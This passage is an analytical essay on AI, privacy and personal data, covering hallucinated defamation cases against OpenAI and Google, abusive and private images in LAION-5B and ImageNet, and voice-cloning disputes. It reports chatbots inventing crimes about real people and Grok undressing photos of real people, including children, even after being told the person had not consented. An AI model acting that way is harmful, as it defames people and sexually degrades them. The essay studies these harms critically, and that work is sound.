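ChatGPT stopped calling Holmen a murderer after OpenAI gave it the ability to search the web. noyb's *AI hallucinations* (2025) argues that the false information may still be inside the system and that the GDPR applies to it there too. But if the model made up the story while answering, there may never have been a stored version to erase. The saved conversation is a more concrete worry, because a model trained on it could learn the invented story as fact.

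The Irish Data Protection Commission now leads the case. In late November 2026, noyb's *Artificial Intelligence* still listed it as pending, with no new entry since June 2025. The list also showed as open an earlier complaint, which noyb filed in April 2024 over a public figure's wrong date of birth. OpenAI's new Irish subsidiary made Ireland's regulator the lead authority, and the Cross-Border Data Forum suggests that other countries' proceedings over ChatGPT's launch may have been absorbed or frozen as a result.

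### Walters and Starbuck

The United States has no general federal data-protection law, and people there have sued for defamation instead. Mark Walters, a radio host, sued OpenAI after ChatGPT generated an answer for a journalist accusing Walters of embezzlement. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, after both sides had gathered evidence. As Judge Adams recounts in *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026), a later Delaware ruling, the Georgia court asked whether a reasonable reader in the circumstances would have believed the answer, and whether the journalist actually believed it. The journalist had not believed it, and OpenAI had shown its users warnings. Walters also had no evidence that anyone at the company could have known that this answer would probably be false, and OpenAI's knowledge that its chatbot could hallucinate was not enough.

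A developer can hardly know about an invented story before the model has produced it. Not knowing is a weaker excuse after someone has complained, which is why notice matters so much in Robby Starbuck's case.

Starbuck, a conservative activist, first complained to Google in December 2023, after its chatbot Bard linked him to a white supremacist. A Google employee contacted him the same day, but she resigned two months later, telling him she had tried to help without success. He sent Google's legal department two letters in the summer of 2025. He is suing over 22 answers that Google's AI tools gave after both letters, between 14 August and 17 October 2025. According to these answers, several women had accused him of sexual assault, he had taken part in the 2021 riot at the US Capitol, and he had shot a man in the leg. Two of the answers mentioned an ex-wife who does not exist. Google does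 not claim that any of this is true.

In July 2026 Adams refused to dismiss the suit. At this stage, a Delaware judge accepts the plaintiff's factual allegations and asks only whether the plaintiff could conceivably win. Google had also assumed, for its motion, that an AI answer can be defamatory, so the court did not have to decide whether it can.

Google argued that its warnings stopped any reasonable person from relying on the answers and showed that it had acted without malice. Adams held that the court could not yet consider the warnings, because it had no evidence of their wording or who saw them. As a public figure, Starbuck must eventually prove that the responsible people at Google knew the statements were false or recklessly disregarded whether they were. His letters could help him prove this if they listed the statements and reached the right staff.

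Other parts of his case look weaker. Starbuck alleges that Google's chatbot produced statements that it had given false information about him to 2,843,917 users and that Google had deliberately engineered its bias. Adams let these allegations stand for now because the court could not rule them out. But the chatbot's statements may also be false, since models readily invent exact, unsourced figures like this one, and Starbuck's whole complaint is that these tools make things up about him.

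Holmen would probably have gained little from an American defamation suit because, as far as anyone knows, only he had seen the answer before he made it public.

### Two German rulings

German courts have been quicker to hold a company responsible. In 2026 a Munich court ruled on AI Overviews, the summaries that Google places above its search results. One summary had linked two publishing companies to dishonest business practices, citing a law firm's warning notice that actually concerned a different company (UTS, 2026). Google relied on the protection that search engines have when they list other people's content, but the court held that the summary was Google's own content. According to Oxford Law Blogs, the court reasoned that earlier courts had spared search engines from broad monitoring duties because nobody could use the internet without them. It found that people can manage without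 an AI summary, since the links already guide them through the material.

Google said it would appeal, according to Tech Times' *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable* (2026). The publishers are companies, so they could not have brought Holmen's complaint, but the court's argument about summaries would apply equally to a summary about a person.

The Aachen case concerned a doctor who had been a professor at a university hospital. On 28 August 2026 a colleague told him what Google's AI Mode, which writes full answers to searches, produced for his name together with the German word for being released from duties. According to the answer, he had been suspended, had a criminal conviction and had fought several cases in the labour courts. These details were about another former professor. Pfitzer (2026) recounts in *Google haftet für den KI-Modus* that the doctor wrote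 to Google the same day, and Google replied that it would take no action. A lawyer's letter in September also failed, and similar texts appeared when he tried other search terms.

The Aachen court then issued a preliminary injunction against the false answers. It held Google liable as a "Störer", a term in German law for someone who contributes to a violation and can be ordered to stop it without being its author. This basis is more cautious than the Munich court's finding that Google was responsible for its own content. The injunction still came quickly. *Google haftet für KI-Falschaussagen* (Schebitz, 2026) reported it on 8 October, less than six weeks after the doctor learned of the answer, while Holmen has waited more than a year and a half for a decision.

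### Can a text predictor be wrong about someone?

A developer might object that a language model cannot make a false statement about Holmen, because it only predicts text, has no beliefs and doesn't vouch for its output. On this view, users who treat the output as information are making their own mistake.

The comparison with Scrabble tiles is flawed because nobody sells them as a way to find out about people. A credit agency's database has no beliefs either, but banks act on its entries, which is a good reason to require accuracy. Under Article 5(1)(d), accuracy depends on the purpose for which a company uses the data. An invented murder is fine when a user asks for a crime novel, but a company that offers answers to questions like "Who is Arve Hjalmar Holmen?" is using the data to inform people, so an invented murder there is inaccurate.

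The Prindle Institute (2026) describes a dilemma for companies that disown their chatbots' output. They can say that chatbots can be responsible for their actions, but few developers would want to defend that view in general. If chatbots can't be responsible, the obvious candidate for responsibility is the company that built and deployed them.

The objection is stronger against claims about the stored model. Before anyone asks about Holmen, the model may contain no sentence about him, only parameters that could produce many different sentences. Whether those parameters contain personal data remains disputed. So even if the objection fails for the answer Holmen read, it is harder to say what was inaccurate before he asked.

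Another defence relies on ChatGPT's disclaimer that it can make mistakes and that users should check important information. noyb replies that a company cannot escape a legal duty by announcing that it does not comply with it. This reply is stronger for accuracy than for defamation. A false date of birth is still false with a disclaimer under it, but defamation depends partly on what a reasonable reader would believe, which a clear warning can affect, as in Walters's case. The Munich court also rejected Google's argument that users should verify answers themselves, but partly because the summary carried no visible warning, so a company could still argue that a prominent warning is a defence.

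A general disclaimer also gives readers little help, because the same sentence appears below an answer about Einstein's birthday, which models seldom get wrong, and below one about Holmen. Claims about the private man are particularly hard to check. His four news items don't mention a prison sentence, but that doesn't show he never served one. A specific warning that the chatbot has found almost nothing reliable about him would be far more useful, but a chatbot that gives this warning might as well not answer.

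### When less data means more invention

The private man could ask developers to leave his four news items out of their training data. The GDPR's data minimisation rule, which bars taking more data than the purpose requires, supports his request. But if he succeeds and someone then asks a chatbot who he is, the model will probably make up details that fit his name, unless its developer has trained it to decline.

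Taken literally, the statistical argument implies that a person who wants models to describe him correctly should appear in the training data as often as possible. Staufer's tests fit this, since models picked out true facts more reliably for people with a larger presence on the web. This is a bad option for someone who values his privacy, because he would have to reveal more about himself so that a product he may never have used could describe him correctly.

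It might not even work, because more articles about the choir would not teach a model his birthday. One of the four items, the trial report, also puts his name next to the word "fraud", much as Bernklau's name appeared next to the crimes he reported on. Leaving out the report might make the most damaging error less likely but vague inventions more likely. An experiment using Wei and colleagues' paired models could measure which effect is larger.

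Correcting an error can also require personal information. To replace a wrong date of birth, for example, a company needs the right one. If OpenAI trained ChatGPT to describe Holmen accurately, it would have to use true information about a family that has never sought attention. Declining to answer doesn't require such information, so minimisation and accuracy conflict mainly when a model has to produce an answer. But declining would disadvantage some people, such as a self-employed plumber who has as small a web presence as the private man but might want chatbots to recommend him.

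### Which remedies act on training

The possible remedies differ in the errors they can fix and in whether they change the model itself.

| Remedy | Where it acts | What it can fix | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaning the sources | On the data, before training | False or outdated material | Does nothing for invention |
| Retraining on corrected data | Training | False or outdated material already in a model | Very expensive, and gaps in the data remain |
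| Fine-tuning on the truth | Training | Errors about one person | Needs more data about that person |
| Rewarding "I don't know" | Training | Invention | Fewer answers |
| Retrieval | Output | Outdated facts and some invention | Can still mix people up |
| Output filter | Output | A known false statement | Different wording may get past it |

Cleaning the sources would have helped with a newspaper's misprint but not with the false answer about Holmen, which seems to have had no source. Retraining has the same limit. noyb argues that only retraining the whole model could make Holmen sure that the false answer is gone, but a model retrained without any data about him would still have no facts about him to report. Fine-tuning a model on new information can reduce hallucination at first and then increase it, according to research that Kalai and colleagues cite.

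Retrieval means that the system looks up documents, usually on the web, before it answers. This helps the private man because, if the newspaper corrects an article, the next answer can use the corrected version without retraining. But it also shows an old trial report to anyone who types his name. The security company JetStream describes a test that *The New York Times* commissioned, using 4,326 Google searches with short factual questions. AI Overviews answered accurately 85% of the time in October 2025 and 91% in February 2026. But over the same period, the share of accurate answers whose sources did not fully support them rose from 37% to 56%. A system that looks things up can also attach what it finds to the wrong person, and the rulings from Munich and Aachen both concerned tools built into a search engine.

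Filters are the easiest remedy for a single complaint. When noyb complained about the wrong date of birth, OpenAI said that it could not correct the data but could block it in response to certain prompts. Blocking did not fully solve the Aachen doctor's problem, because new search terms produced similar texts. Blocking a name altogether would be more thorough, but it would also affect everyone else with that name, and the company would have to keep a list of the people who had asked not to appear.

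Developers can also make a system decline through an output rule, such as requiring two reliable sources before it makes any claim about a private person's conduct. Teaching the model to decline goes further, because it protects people who have never complained and may not know what a chatbot says about them. Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucination is inevitable only for base models, the text predictors produced before post-training. A simple system could avoid it by answering a fixed set of questions from a database and replying "I don't know" to everything else. A general chatbot has to be more useful than that, but its developer can still decide how heavily to penalise a confident false answer about a person. The private man therefore has a claim on how the model is trained, whether or not his own data was used, and the developer can meet that claim without collecting anything more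 about him.

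## Dignity: not being degraded or treated as mere material

Even if a chatbot described the nurse's brother accurately and repeated only what his sister had already made public, he could still feel that a company had treated him badly. People tend to call this a complaint about dignity, but the word covers at least three claims that need different remedies.

One claim is that nobody may use a person merely as a means to an end. The brother could make this claim against a developer that trained on his sister's posts about him without asking him, even if the posts had been about his cooking. A second claim concerns humiliation, including sexual humiliation, and depends on how a picture or text presents someone. (A flattering imitation that sells toothpaste, or one of a dead relative, raises the question of who controls a persona, which is a different interest.) A third claim depends on the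 subject matter. Someone may not mind a company training on his complaint about a bus route but mind very much if it trains on accounts of his operation, his seizures or his childhood.

Dignity is a separate interest from accuracy. If a stranger makes a fake nude of a woman and labels it as fake, nobody who sees it will believe anything false about her, but the image still degrades her.

### The Kantian argument

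In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Immanuel Kant argued that we must treat humanity, in ourselves and in others, always as an end and never merely as a means. The word "merely" matters because people use each other all the time. A passenger uses a bus driver to get to work, but the driver has agreed to drive for her own reasons. Kant's example of treating someone merely as a means is a man who borrows money on a promise he knows he will break. The lender cannot agree to this, since the trick works only while he doesn't know about it.

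Applied to training, the argument has four premises:

1. It is wrong to use a person merely as a means.
2. Using a person for one's own purposes, without giving them a real chance to refuse, is using them merely as a means.
3. A developer that trains a model on a record of someone's life uses that person, and not only a file.
4. Developers gave most people in scraped data no real chance to refuse.

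If all four are true, training on scraped records wrongs the people in them, whatever the finished model produces.

The claim about developers is largely true of the past. Privacy International points out that much of the data was already online before 2022, and that hardly anyone at that time could have expected this use of their writing. It also notes that most ways of objecting did not exist when the first chatbots came out.

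The premise about having no chance to refuse is more doubtful, because it goes further than Kant's example. The lender could not have agreed, but the nurse's brother could have if anyone had asked him. Scraping also works even when people know about it. The premise is also too broad, since a tourist who finds the station by following people with suitcases gives them no chance to refuse, yet surely does them no wrong. A defender could narrow the premise to cases where someone has good reason to expect a refusal and goes ahead anyway. It would then cover a crawler that copies a support group's posts against the site's instructions, but not one that copies a recipe whose author would gladly have agreed.

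### Does training use anyone?

The usual objection is that training doesn't use a person, because it extracts statistical patterns and singles nobody out. The thread about the brother's seizures adjusts the parameters very slightly, as do millions of other texts, and the model would be practically the same without it. A dictionary editor who reads ten thousand old letters to see how people used the word "reckon" is using the letters, but it would be odd to say that she is using the people who wrote them.

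I think this is right for most items in a training set, but a developer that tunes a model on one person's photographs can't say it. It is also uncomfortable to tell the brother that his illness made no difference because plenty of similar posts would have done just as well. That comes close to telling him that he is replaceable, and Kant held that only things with a price can be replaced by something of equal value, while persons have a dignity and no equivalent. But a census also counts people as interchangeable units, and the German court accepted that as long as officials protected the individual records. Treating someone as one of many can therefore be compatible with respect.

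Another reply is that even if the point about patterns is right, the developer had already done wrong in how it took the material. Solove and Hartzog (2025) give the fullest legal version of this argument in *The Great Scrape*. They argue that scraping personal data violates nearly every principle of privacy law, including fairness, transparency and consent, and that scrapers have avoided accountability by acting as if anything public were free to take. Like Nissenbaum, they think that collecting data in bulk is a different act from looking at one page.

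They also observe that most lawsuits over scraping are between a company that scrapes and one that doesn't want to be scraped, and concern property and contracts. The people whose data is at stake rarely have a representative in court. A Kantian would see a problem in two companies arguing over who may have the brother's medical history while he takes no part in the case.

However, Solove and Hartzog don't rely on Kant, and they don't want a ban. Search engines, journalists and researchers all scrape, and the web would be much less useful if they couldn't. They propose that the law require a legitimate basis for scraping, encourage it where it serves the public interest, and restrict it for harmful or risky uses. This is sensible, but it weakens the rejoinder. If the wrong lay entirely in taking data without asking, a reporter who scraped rental adverts to expose discrimination would be as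 guilty as a company building a chatbot. If the purpose matters too, we have to ask what training is for and what it does to people, and the rejoinder was supposed to avoid those questions.

It also misses some cases. Suppose a hospital trains a model on twenty years of its own patients' photographs. The hospital hasn't scraped anything and may even have satisfied the special rules for health data, but a patient could still object to the use of her illness as training material because of what the photographs show.

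### Medical photographs

In September 2022, a Californian artist who goes by Lapine uploaded a recent photo of her face to a website called Have I Been Trained. The site searches LAION-5B, a dataset published by the German nonprofit LAION that contains about 5.85 billion links to images on the web, each with a caption. Developers use the links to download the images, and Stability AI trained its image generator Stable Diffusion on parts of the collection.

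The search found two pictures that Lapine's surgeon had taken of her in 2013. She has a genetic condition that affects her skin, bones and teeth, and the pictures showed her face before and after reconstructive procedures. According to Ars Technica's *Artist finds private medical record photos in popular AI training data set* (2022), she had signed a form that allowed only her doctor to use them. The surgeon died in 2018, and she suspects that someone took the pictures from his files. While checking her story, Ars Technica found thousands of similar photographs of other patients.

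A friend of Lapine's asked on LAION's chat server how to get the pictures removed. An engineer answered that the best way was to ask the website that hosted them, since LAION held only links. LAION had a removal form, but only Europeans could use it, and only for photos with a person's name attached. Lapine's photos carried no name, which gave her some protection from strangers but meant she couldn't have used the form even if she had lived in Europe.

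Nobody at the time could make a model produce Lapine's face on request, so a filter on outputs would have had nothing to block. She objected that the photo was "part of a product", and only leaving it out of training could have prevented that. The Decoder's *Patient images in LAION datasets are only a sample* argues that medical images can be very useful in training, for example for medical AI, and that the mistake was that hers were ever online. The leak came first, and LAION didn't cause it. But Lapine compared the dataset to receiving stolen property, and someone who receives stolen goods in good faith may still have to return them.

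### Children's photographs

In June 2024, Human Rights Watch (2024) reported that LAION-5B contained links to 170 identifiable photos of Brazilian children. A month later, Human Rights Watch's *Australia* (2024) added 190 photos of Australian children. The organisation had reviewed less than 0.0001% of the dataset, or fewer than 6,000 images. These counts can't be reliably scaled up to the whole dataset, because researchers looking for children from two countries presumably did not pick images at random, but the true total is very likely much larger.

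The photos showed scenes from births to school carnivals. One caption gave the full names and ages of two boys, three and four years old, and the name of their preschool in Perth. Human Rights Watch found no other information about the boys online. Another picture came from a YouTube video that its maker had set to "unlisted", which kept it out of the site's search results. Even the narrow version of the Kantian premise applies to that picture, since hiding a video from searches is a fairly clear sign that its maker would have refused.

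A two-year-old can't consent to having her photo used for training, and a parent who posts it for the grandparents hasn't consented on her behalf. Parents may decide many things for their children, but normally for the children's good, and it is hard to see how training on the photo benefits her. In a submission to the UN Committee on the Rights of the Child, Human Rights Watch (2024) cited three articles of the children's rights convention, on the right to be heard, privacy, and protection from sexual exploitation. Training on children's photos without asking anyone bears directly on the first two. Whether it leads to sexual exploitation depends on what people do with the finished model.

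The evidence here is less direct. At least 85 Brazilian girls reported that classmates used AI tools to make sexually explicit fakes of them, and about 50 girls in Melbourne reported something similar. Human Rights Watch argues that models can make convincing clones of any child because they were trained on real children. But whoever made these fakes supplied photos from the girls' own social media profiles after the models were trained, so keeping those girls out of the training data would not have protected them. Keeping all children out might plausibly have made the tools worse at depicting any child, though Human Rights Watch did not test this. If so, that would be a reason to exclude one girl's photos to protect other girls, much as Viljoen's account would suggest.

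LAION disputed that models could reproduce personal data verbatim and argued that children and their guardians should take the photos off the web, but it still removed them from its dataset. Human Rights Watch's *720 Australian and Brazilian Children Better Protected from AI Misuse* (2024) confirmed the removal but noted that the photos' influence could not be removed from models trained on the earlier dataset. This matters to some families even if no model ever reproduces a face. Many First Nations peoples in Australia restrict the reproduction of photographs of a dead person during mourning, and nobody can withdraw a photograph from a trained model for that period.

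### Abuse images in LAION-5B

Some of the links in the same dataset led to child sexual abuse material. In *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (2023), David Thiel set out to measure how much. Thiel was chief technologist at the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group that studied the misuse of online technology. The law does not let researchers go looking for such images, so he needed a method that didn't require viewing them.

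In *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data* (Hendrix, 2023), Thiel explains how he searched LAION's dataset for child abuse images. He started with the links that LAION's software had rated as most likely unsafe and sent them to PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service that compares an image's fingerprint with those of known abuse images. A Canadian child-protection centre, which may legally view such material, checked the matches. Thiel then searched the dataset for images whose mathematical representation was close to that of a confirmed match, which produced hundreds of thousands of new candidates for PhotoDNA. A separate classifier checked for abuse images that nobody had catalogued. Thiel also compared exact file fingerprints with a list from an American centre.

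404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* reports 3,226 suspected instances of child sexual abuse material, of which outside bodies validated 1,008. Around 30% of the links Thiel checked were dead, so he could not tell what developers had downloaded from them in earlier years. His gut feeling was that the real number was two to five times what he found.

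LAION withdrew the dataset at once and published a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, in August 2024. LAION (2024) compared the dataset's links with more than 16 million fingerprints from child-protection organisations and removed 2,236 matches, many of them probably dead. If it had deleted only those, anyone could have compared the two versions to get a list of addresses for abuse images. LAION therefore also removed tens of millions of other suspicious or explicit entries to hide the illegal ones among them. About 5.5 billion pairs remained.

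LAION's upper bound of 2,236 covers only images that the organisations already knew about. Thiel's guess also included images that nobody had catalogued, so the two numbers do not contradict each other, although LAION says that its figure refutes claims of many thousands.

Excluding the images from the training data would have prevented a further wrong to the children in them. Someone had abused the children and circulated the images, and developers then used those images to build a product. Limiting the model's outputs does not address that use. Thiel also thought the images' inclusion was avoidable, since a child-safety organisation could have helped LAION filter out every known image while it was assembling the dataset.

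Exclusion would have done less to stop people from generating new abuse images. Thiel accepts in the report that a model can combine what it has learned about children with what it has learned about sex, even if its training data contained no abuse images. The abuse images probably still had some influence, and repeated copies reinforced the likeness of particular victims. To remove the ability, developers would have to exclude far more, and Thiel suggested excluding either all explicit images or all images of children. Even that would protect people only until someone retrained the model. By the end of 2023 there were probably thousands of variants of Stable Diffusion 1.5, and hobbyists had trained many of them further on explicit material they supplied themselves.

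### Insulting labels in ImageNet

ImageNet, an older dataset used mostly to teach programs to recognise objects, shows a more ordinary kind of degradation. Its makers collected photos of people from sites such as Flickr and paid online workers small sums to sort them into categories. In *Excavating AI*, Crawford and Paglen (2021) describe finding a photo of a woman smiling in a bikini labelled "slattern" and one of a young man with a beer labelled "alcoholic".

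In 2019 the pair put a program called *ImageNet Roulette* online. They had trained it only on ImageNet's 2,833 categories of people, and visitors could upload a photo to see how it classified them. As the program spread, ImageNet's makers announced the results of their own year-long review. The Art Newspaper (2019) reported that they had found 438 categories offensive in any context and another 1,155 offensive in some, which together make up 56% of the categories for people. The makers planned to remove 600,000 images, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Art Project Shows Racial Biases in Artificial Intelligence System*.

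A company could easily have stopped its program from showing such a label to users, but the woman's picture would still have been filed under an insult in every copy of the dataset. The remedy therefore had to come before training. Changing the label to "woman on a beach" would have ended the humiliation without removing the picture, although her holiday photo would still have been in ImageNet without her consent.

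ImageNet's makers have since acted on the labels, and LAION urges everyone to switch to its cleaned dataset. Google had already kept its image generator Imagen, which was built on a LAION dataset, from the public in 2022, after an audit found pornography and racist slurs in the data (Fortune, 2023). But outsiders could find these problems only because the datasets were open. Human Rights Watch points out that nobody outside the companies examines the private ones, and a patient in Lapine's position today would usually have no dataset to search.

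### Sexualised images made with Grok

In late 2025 and early 2026, users of the social network X could post a photo of a real person and tell Grok, the site's built-in chatbot, to undress them. Grok complied, including with photos of children. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites a figure from the campaign group Center for Countering Digital Hate of at least 23,000 child sexual abuse images made and spread this way.

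Excluding the victims' data from training would have made no difference to them. A girl whose face appeared in no dataset was as exposed as anyone else, because the user supplied the photo and the model needed only a general idea of what bodies look like. Vergnolle mentions an accusation that Grok's developer trained it on abuse material. If true, that would be a separate wrong to the children in that material, but it isn't needed to explain what Grok did. Excluding all images of naked bodies could help, because a model trained without them would be much worse at undressing people. But it would also exclude medical illustration and much art.

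Grok failed mainly because its limits on output were inadequate. According to internal documents cited by Vergnolle, Grok's safety team had two or three members for most of 2025, when the chatbot had tens of millions of users. The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to look for such dangers in advance, but X's three annual risk reports under the act never mentioned Grok. One rated the spread of child abuse material as a low risk.

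X first responded by warning users that they would face consequences for making illegal content with Grok, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). Those users are certainly to blame, but they needed a tool, and X supplied one that would make such content in seconds for anyone who asked. The company also can't excuse this by saying that a chatbot can't know whether the person in a photo agreed. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) cites a Reuters investigation in which Grok went on producing sexualised images even when users told it that the person had not consented.

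Regulators have moved slowly. The British media regulator Ofcom opened an investigation into X in January 2026, with a possible fine of up to 10% of the company's worldwide revenue. By October it had reached the stage of deciding whether X had met its legal duties. The European Commission's inquiry was still open in early December. The EU has also added a prohibition to its AI Act, and the new rule took effect on 2 December 2026. Faisal (2026) explains in *EU Bans AI 'Nudify' Apps and Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfakes From December 2* that nobody may sell or use a system that makes realistic intimate or sexually explicit images, video or audio of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. A second clause covers child sexual abuse material, and fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover.

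The ban applies to outputs. According to Kitson (2026), in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, providers need adequate technical safeguards, such as safe prompt design or the detection of abuse. Since software can rarely verify consent, the safest course for a general chatbot is probably to refuse to undress anyone who looks like a real person. Some consenting adults will lose a service, but that seems a small loss. Sites that exist only to undress people are a harder problem. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reported a day after the ban began that nine of the ten most popular were still accessible in the EU. Vergnolle doubts that Europe needed a new rule when it had not enforced the old ones, and the fact that those nine sites were still accessible gives her view some support.

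### People who never find out

Lapine discovered her photographs by chance. Most of the other patients whose pictures Ars Technica found will presumably never discover theirs. Has anyone wronged them too?

People can suffer an affront to their dignity without knowing about it. If the affront were only the distress they feel, whoever told them about it would be the one doing the harm. The philosopher Thomas Nagel argued in his essay "Death" (1970) that discovering a betrayal makes us unhappy because it is bad to be betrayed, not the other way around. Lapine's reaction fits this. She was upset about something that had already happened, and it would have happened even if she had never visited the website.

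People who are used merely as a means without knowing it have, if anything, a stronger complaint, because they have no chance to refuse. Humiliation usually needs an audience, but the victim need not be part of it. If a class passes round a fake nude of a girl who is off sick, they have degraded her before she returns, and they may treat her differently for years without her knowing why. It is less clear that a woman is degraded when a man makes a fake nude of her, looks at it alone and deletes it. The EU's prohibition covers this case too, since it applies to generating the image as well as sharing it. I think this is defensible because he has treated her body as his to display, but her complaint is weaker than the schoolgirl's. The complaint against an insulting label that no person ever reads is weaker still.

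Finding out can itself cause harm. Lapine stopped making AI art after she found out. A girl who learns about a fake has to wonder who else has seen it, and a survivor of abuse may also have to live with knowing that a developer trained on the images. Telling everyone may therefore not be kind, but people who are never told can't demand anything. A public search tool lets people choose whether to find out, but Lapine had to upload her face to another website to check whether a dataset contained it. For medical photographs, abuse images and pictures of children, developers could avoid much of this dilemma by checking for such material before training, so that protection doesn't depend on people searching for their own images.

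## Voice, face and name: not having one's persona taken over

A persona is the set of features by which others recognise a person, such as their name, face and voice. A digital replica is a computer-generated imitation of an identifiable person's voice or appearance. People may object to a replica of themselves even if it is flattering and reveals nothing private.

The most familiar reason is deception. A fraudster might copy the private man's voice from a choir video and use it to phone his mother, in tears, and ask for money. Another reason is that someone has taken commercial value. If a toothpaste company uses a clearly labelled clone of a famous singer, it deceives nobody, but it gets for free something she charges for. The last reason is that a replica can make people appear to say things they never chose to say. Suppose a neighbour has the private man's voice read out a political speech,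 tells everyone the recording is fake and earns nothing from it. Nobody is deceived and the man loses no money, but people have heard his voice argue for a party he may despise.

A label deals with deception and a fee can settle a commercial complaint, but neither would help the man with the speech, who needed his neighbour to ask him first.

American law developed mainly around commercial value. Most states recognise a right of publicity, which lets people control the commercial use of their name, face and often their voice. New York's version began after a flour company printed Abigail Roberson's portrait on thousands of posters without asking her. The state's highest court ruled against her in 1902, and a year later lawmakers banned the use of a person's name or picture for advertising or trade without written consent. The statute now covers voices too.

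### How a model learns a voice

Engineers used to build a synthetic voice by recording one speaker for many hours and training a model on that speaker alone. Newer systems learn from thousands of speakers and can imitate someone whose voice was not in their training data. A well-documented example is VALL-E, which Microsoft researchers described in 2023. Their software turned each second of speech into 75 steps of eight numerical codes, much as a language model's software turns text into tokens. They trained the model on about 60,000 hours of English from more than 7,000 speakers to predict the next codes from the words and the speech so far. People's voices hardly change from one sentence to the next, so a model that predicts well has to pick up quickly how the current speaker sounds.

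To clone someone's voice, a user supplies three seconds of their speech, a transcript of it and a new sentence. The three seconds are encoded as only 1,800 numbers. The model then generates the new sentence as if the same person were still talking. Its parameters don't change, and the person doesn't have to be one of the 7,000 speakers in its training data.

A model can clone a voice by accident. OpenAI reported in 2024 that its voice model had, on rare occasions during testing, started answering in an imitation of the user's voice.

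Staying out of the training data therefore gives people very little protection against cloning, because a model learns to clone voices from other people's recordings. It likewise gave no protection to the people whom Grok's users digitally undressed. A developer can still get a more faithful clone by tuning a model on a longer recording of one speaker, and in that case training the model is itself copying the persona.

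### Midler and the sound-alike

The leading American ruling on imitated voices, *Midler v. Ford Motor Co* (Noonan, 1988), concerned an imitation by a human singer. In 1985 Ford's advertising agency wanted Bette Midler to sing "Do You Want To Dance" in a car commercial. The agency phoned her manager, who turned the offer down as soon as he heard the word "commercial". It then hired Ula Hedwig, who had been one of Midler's backup singers for ten years, and told her to sound as much like Midler's record as possible. Friends of Hedwig's who heard the result thought Midler was singing.

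The agency had a licence for the song, and copyright law lets anyone imitate a recording. A California statute on using someone's voice didn't help Midler either, because the voice in the commercial was Hedwig's. The trial judge likened the defendants' conduct to that of "the average thief" but found no legal principle against it.

The appeals court found protection for Midler's voice in judge-made law. According to McPherson LLP's *Voice Misappropriation in California*, this was the first ruling that taking a person's voice could violate the right of publicity. The court's argument was partly commercial, since the agency would hardly have asked for Midler, and then hired her former colleague to copy her, if her voice had been worth nothing to it. The court also called a voice "as distinctive and personal as a face" and wrote that to impersonate a singer's voice is "to pirate her identity".

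The ruling applies only when someone deliberately imitates the distinctive and widely known voice of a professional singer to sell a product, so it wouldn't protect the private man. It also doesn't settle which wrong matters most. The agency had misled listeners, avoided paying Midler, and made her appear to promote a car after she had refused, and the court didn't need to separate these wrongs.

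### Johansson and "Sky"

In September 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked the actress Scarlett Johansson to voice ChatGPT, and she declined. The following May the company demonstrated a chatbot voice called Sky that many listeners thought was hers. Johansson said her closest friends couldn't tell the difference and that Altman had contacted her agent again two days before the demonstration. Altman had also posted the single word "her", the title of a 2013 film in which Johansson plays an AI assistant. OpenAI said that it had cast a different actress before it approached Johansson, and that Sky was that actress's natural speaking voice. It withdrew Sky anyway, and no court ruled on the dispute.

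Under the Midler ruling, much would depend on whether OpenAI had imitated Johansson deliberately. OpenAI's two approaches to her and Altman's post suggest that the company at least wanted people to associate Sky with her. But Hedwig changed her voice to sound like Midler, whereas the actress behind Sky, according to OpenAI, used her natural voice. If Johansson could forbid every voice that resembles hers, another woman would lose the right to work with her own voice. A fairer rule would let that actress work but forbid OpenAI to hint that listeners were hearing Johansson.

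David Greene, a former host on the American broadcaster NPR, raised the same problem in January 2026 when he sued Google, alleging that it had based the male voice in NotebookLM, a tool that turns documents into podcast-like conversations, on his. Google said it had hired a professional actor. Training records would be useful evidence in such a case, even if the complaint is entirely about output, because they could show whether Google had used Greene's recordings or the two men merely sound alike.

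### Lehrman v. Lovo

Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage, two voice actors in New York, had much better evidence of copying. Oetken (2025), in *Lehrman v. Lovo, Inc*, sets out their account, which the judge had to treat as true at that stage. In 2019 and 2020 anonymous customers on the freelance site Fiverr hired them to record scripts. Lehrman's customer promised to use the recordings for "research purposes only". Sage's customer told her hers were test scripts for radio adverts and would stay inside the company. Lehrman received $1,200 and Sage $400.

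Both customers worked for Lovo, a company that sells computer-generated narration. In 2023 the actors heard a podcast with a voice that seemed to be Lehrman's. Lovo was selling a clone of his voice under the name "Kyle Snow" and a clone of Sage's as "Sally Coleman". The actors believe that subscribers may have used Lehrman's clone in hundreds of thousands of projects, and his fee would work out to 1.2 cents per project if there were 100,000.

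The actors made separate claims about training and about the clones. Their copyright claim over training failed because they alleged only that Lovo had used the voices to train its software, Genny, and never explained what training is. Oetken therefore couldn't tell which of their rights Lovo might have infringed. The dismissal settles little about whether training infringes copyright, and he let them try again. He also left open whether training might be fair use, the American exception for some unlicensed copying. He did accept that Lovo plausibly had no licence for training, since its employees had promised to use the recordings only for research and test scripts.

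The copyright claim over the clones failed for a more lasting reason. American copyright law does not cover voices, and it lets anyone make a new recording that imitates an old one, even very closely. A smaller claim survived because Lovo had played part of Sage's actual recording to investors.

Oetken also let the actors pursue their claim under New York's old statute on names and pictures. Lovo argued that because lawmakers had added digital replicas of the dead to the law in 2021, they must have meant to leave out replicas of the living. Oetken replied that the state's courts had already treated a recognisable computer-generated image of a living person as a portrait, so lawmakers had no need to mention the living. He applied the same reasoning to voices. The invented names did not defeat the claim, because people could still recognise the actors. He also allowed the actors' claim that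 Lovo had broken its promises.

Lehrman would probably have lost under the Midler ruling, because only his colleagues and friends know his voice well. New York's statute protects any living person, famous or not, but only against uses in advertising or trade, so it would not stop the neighbour with the political speech.

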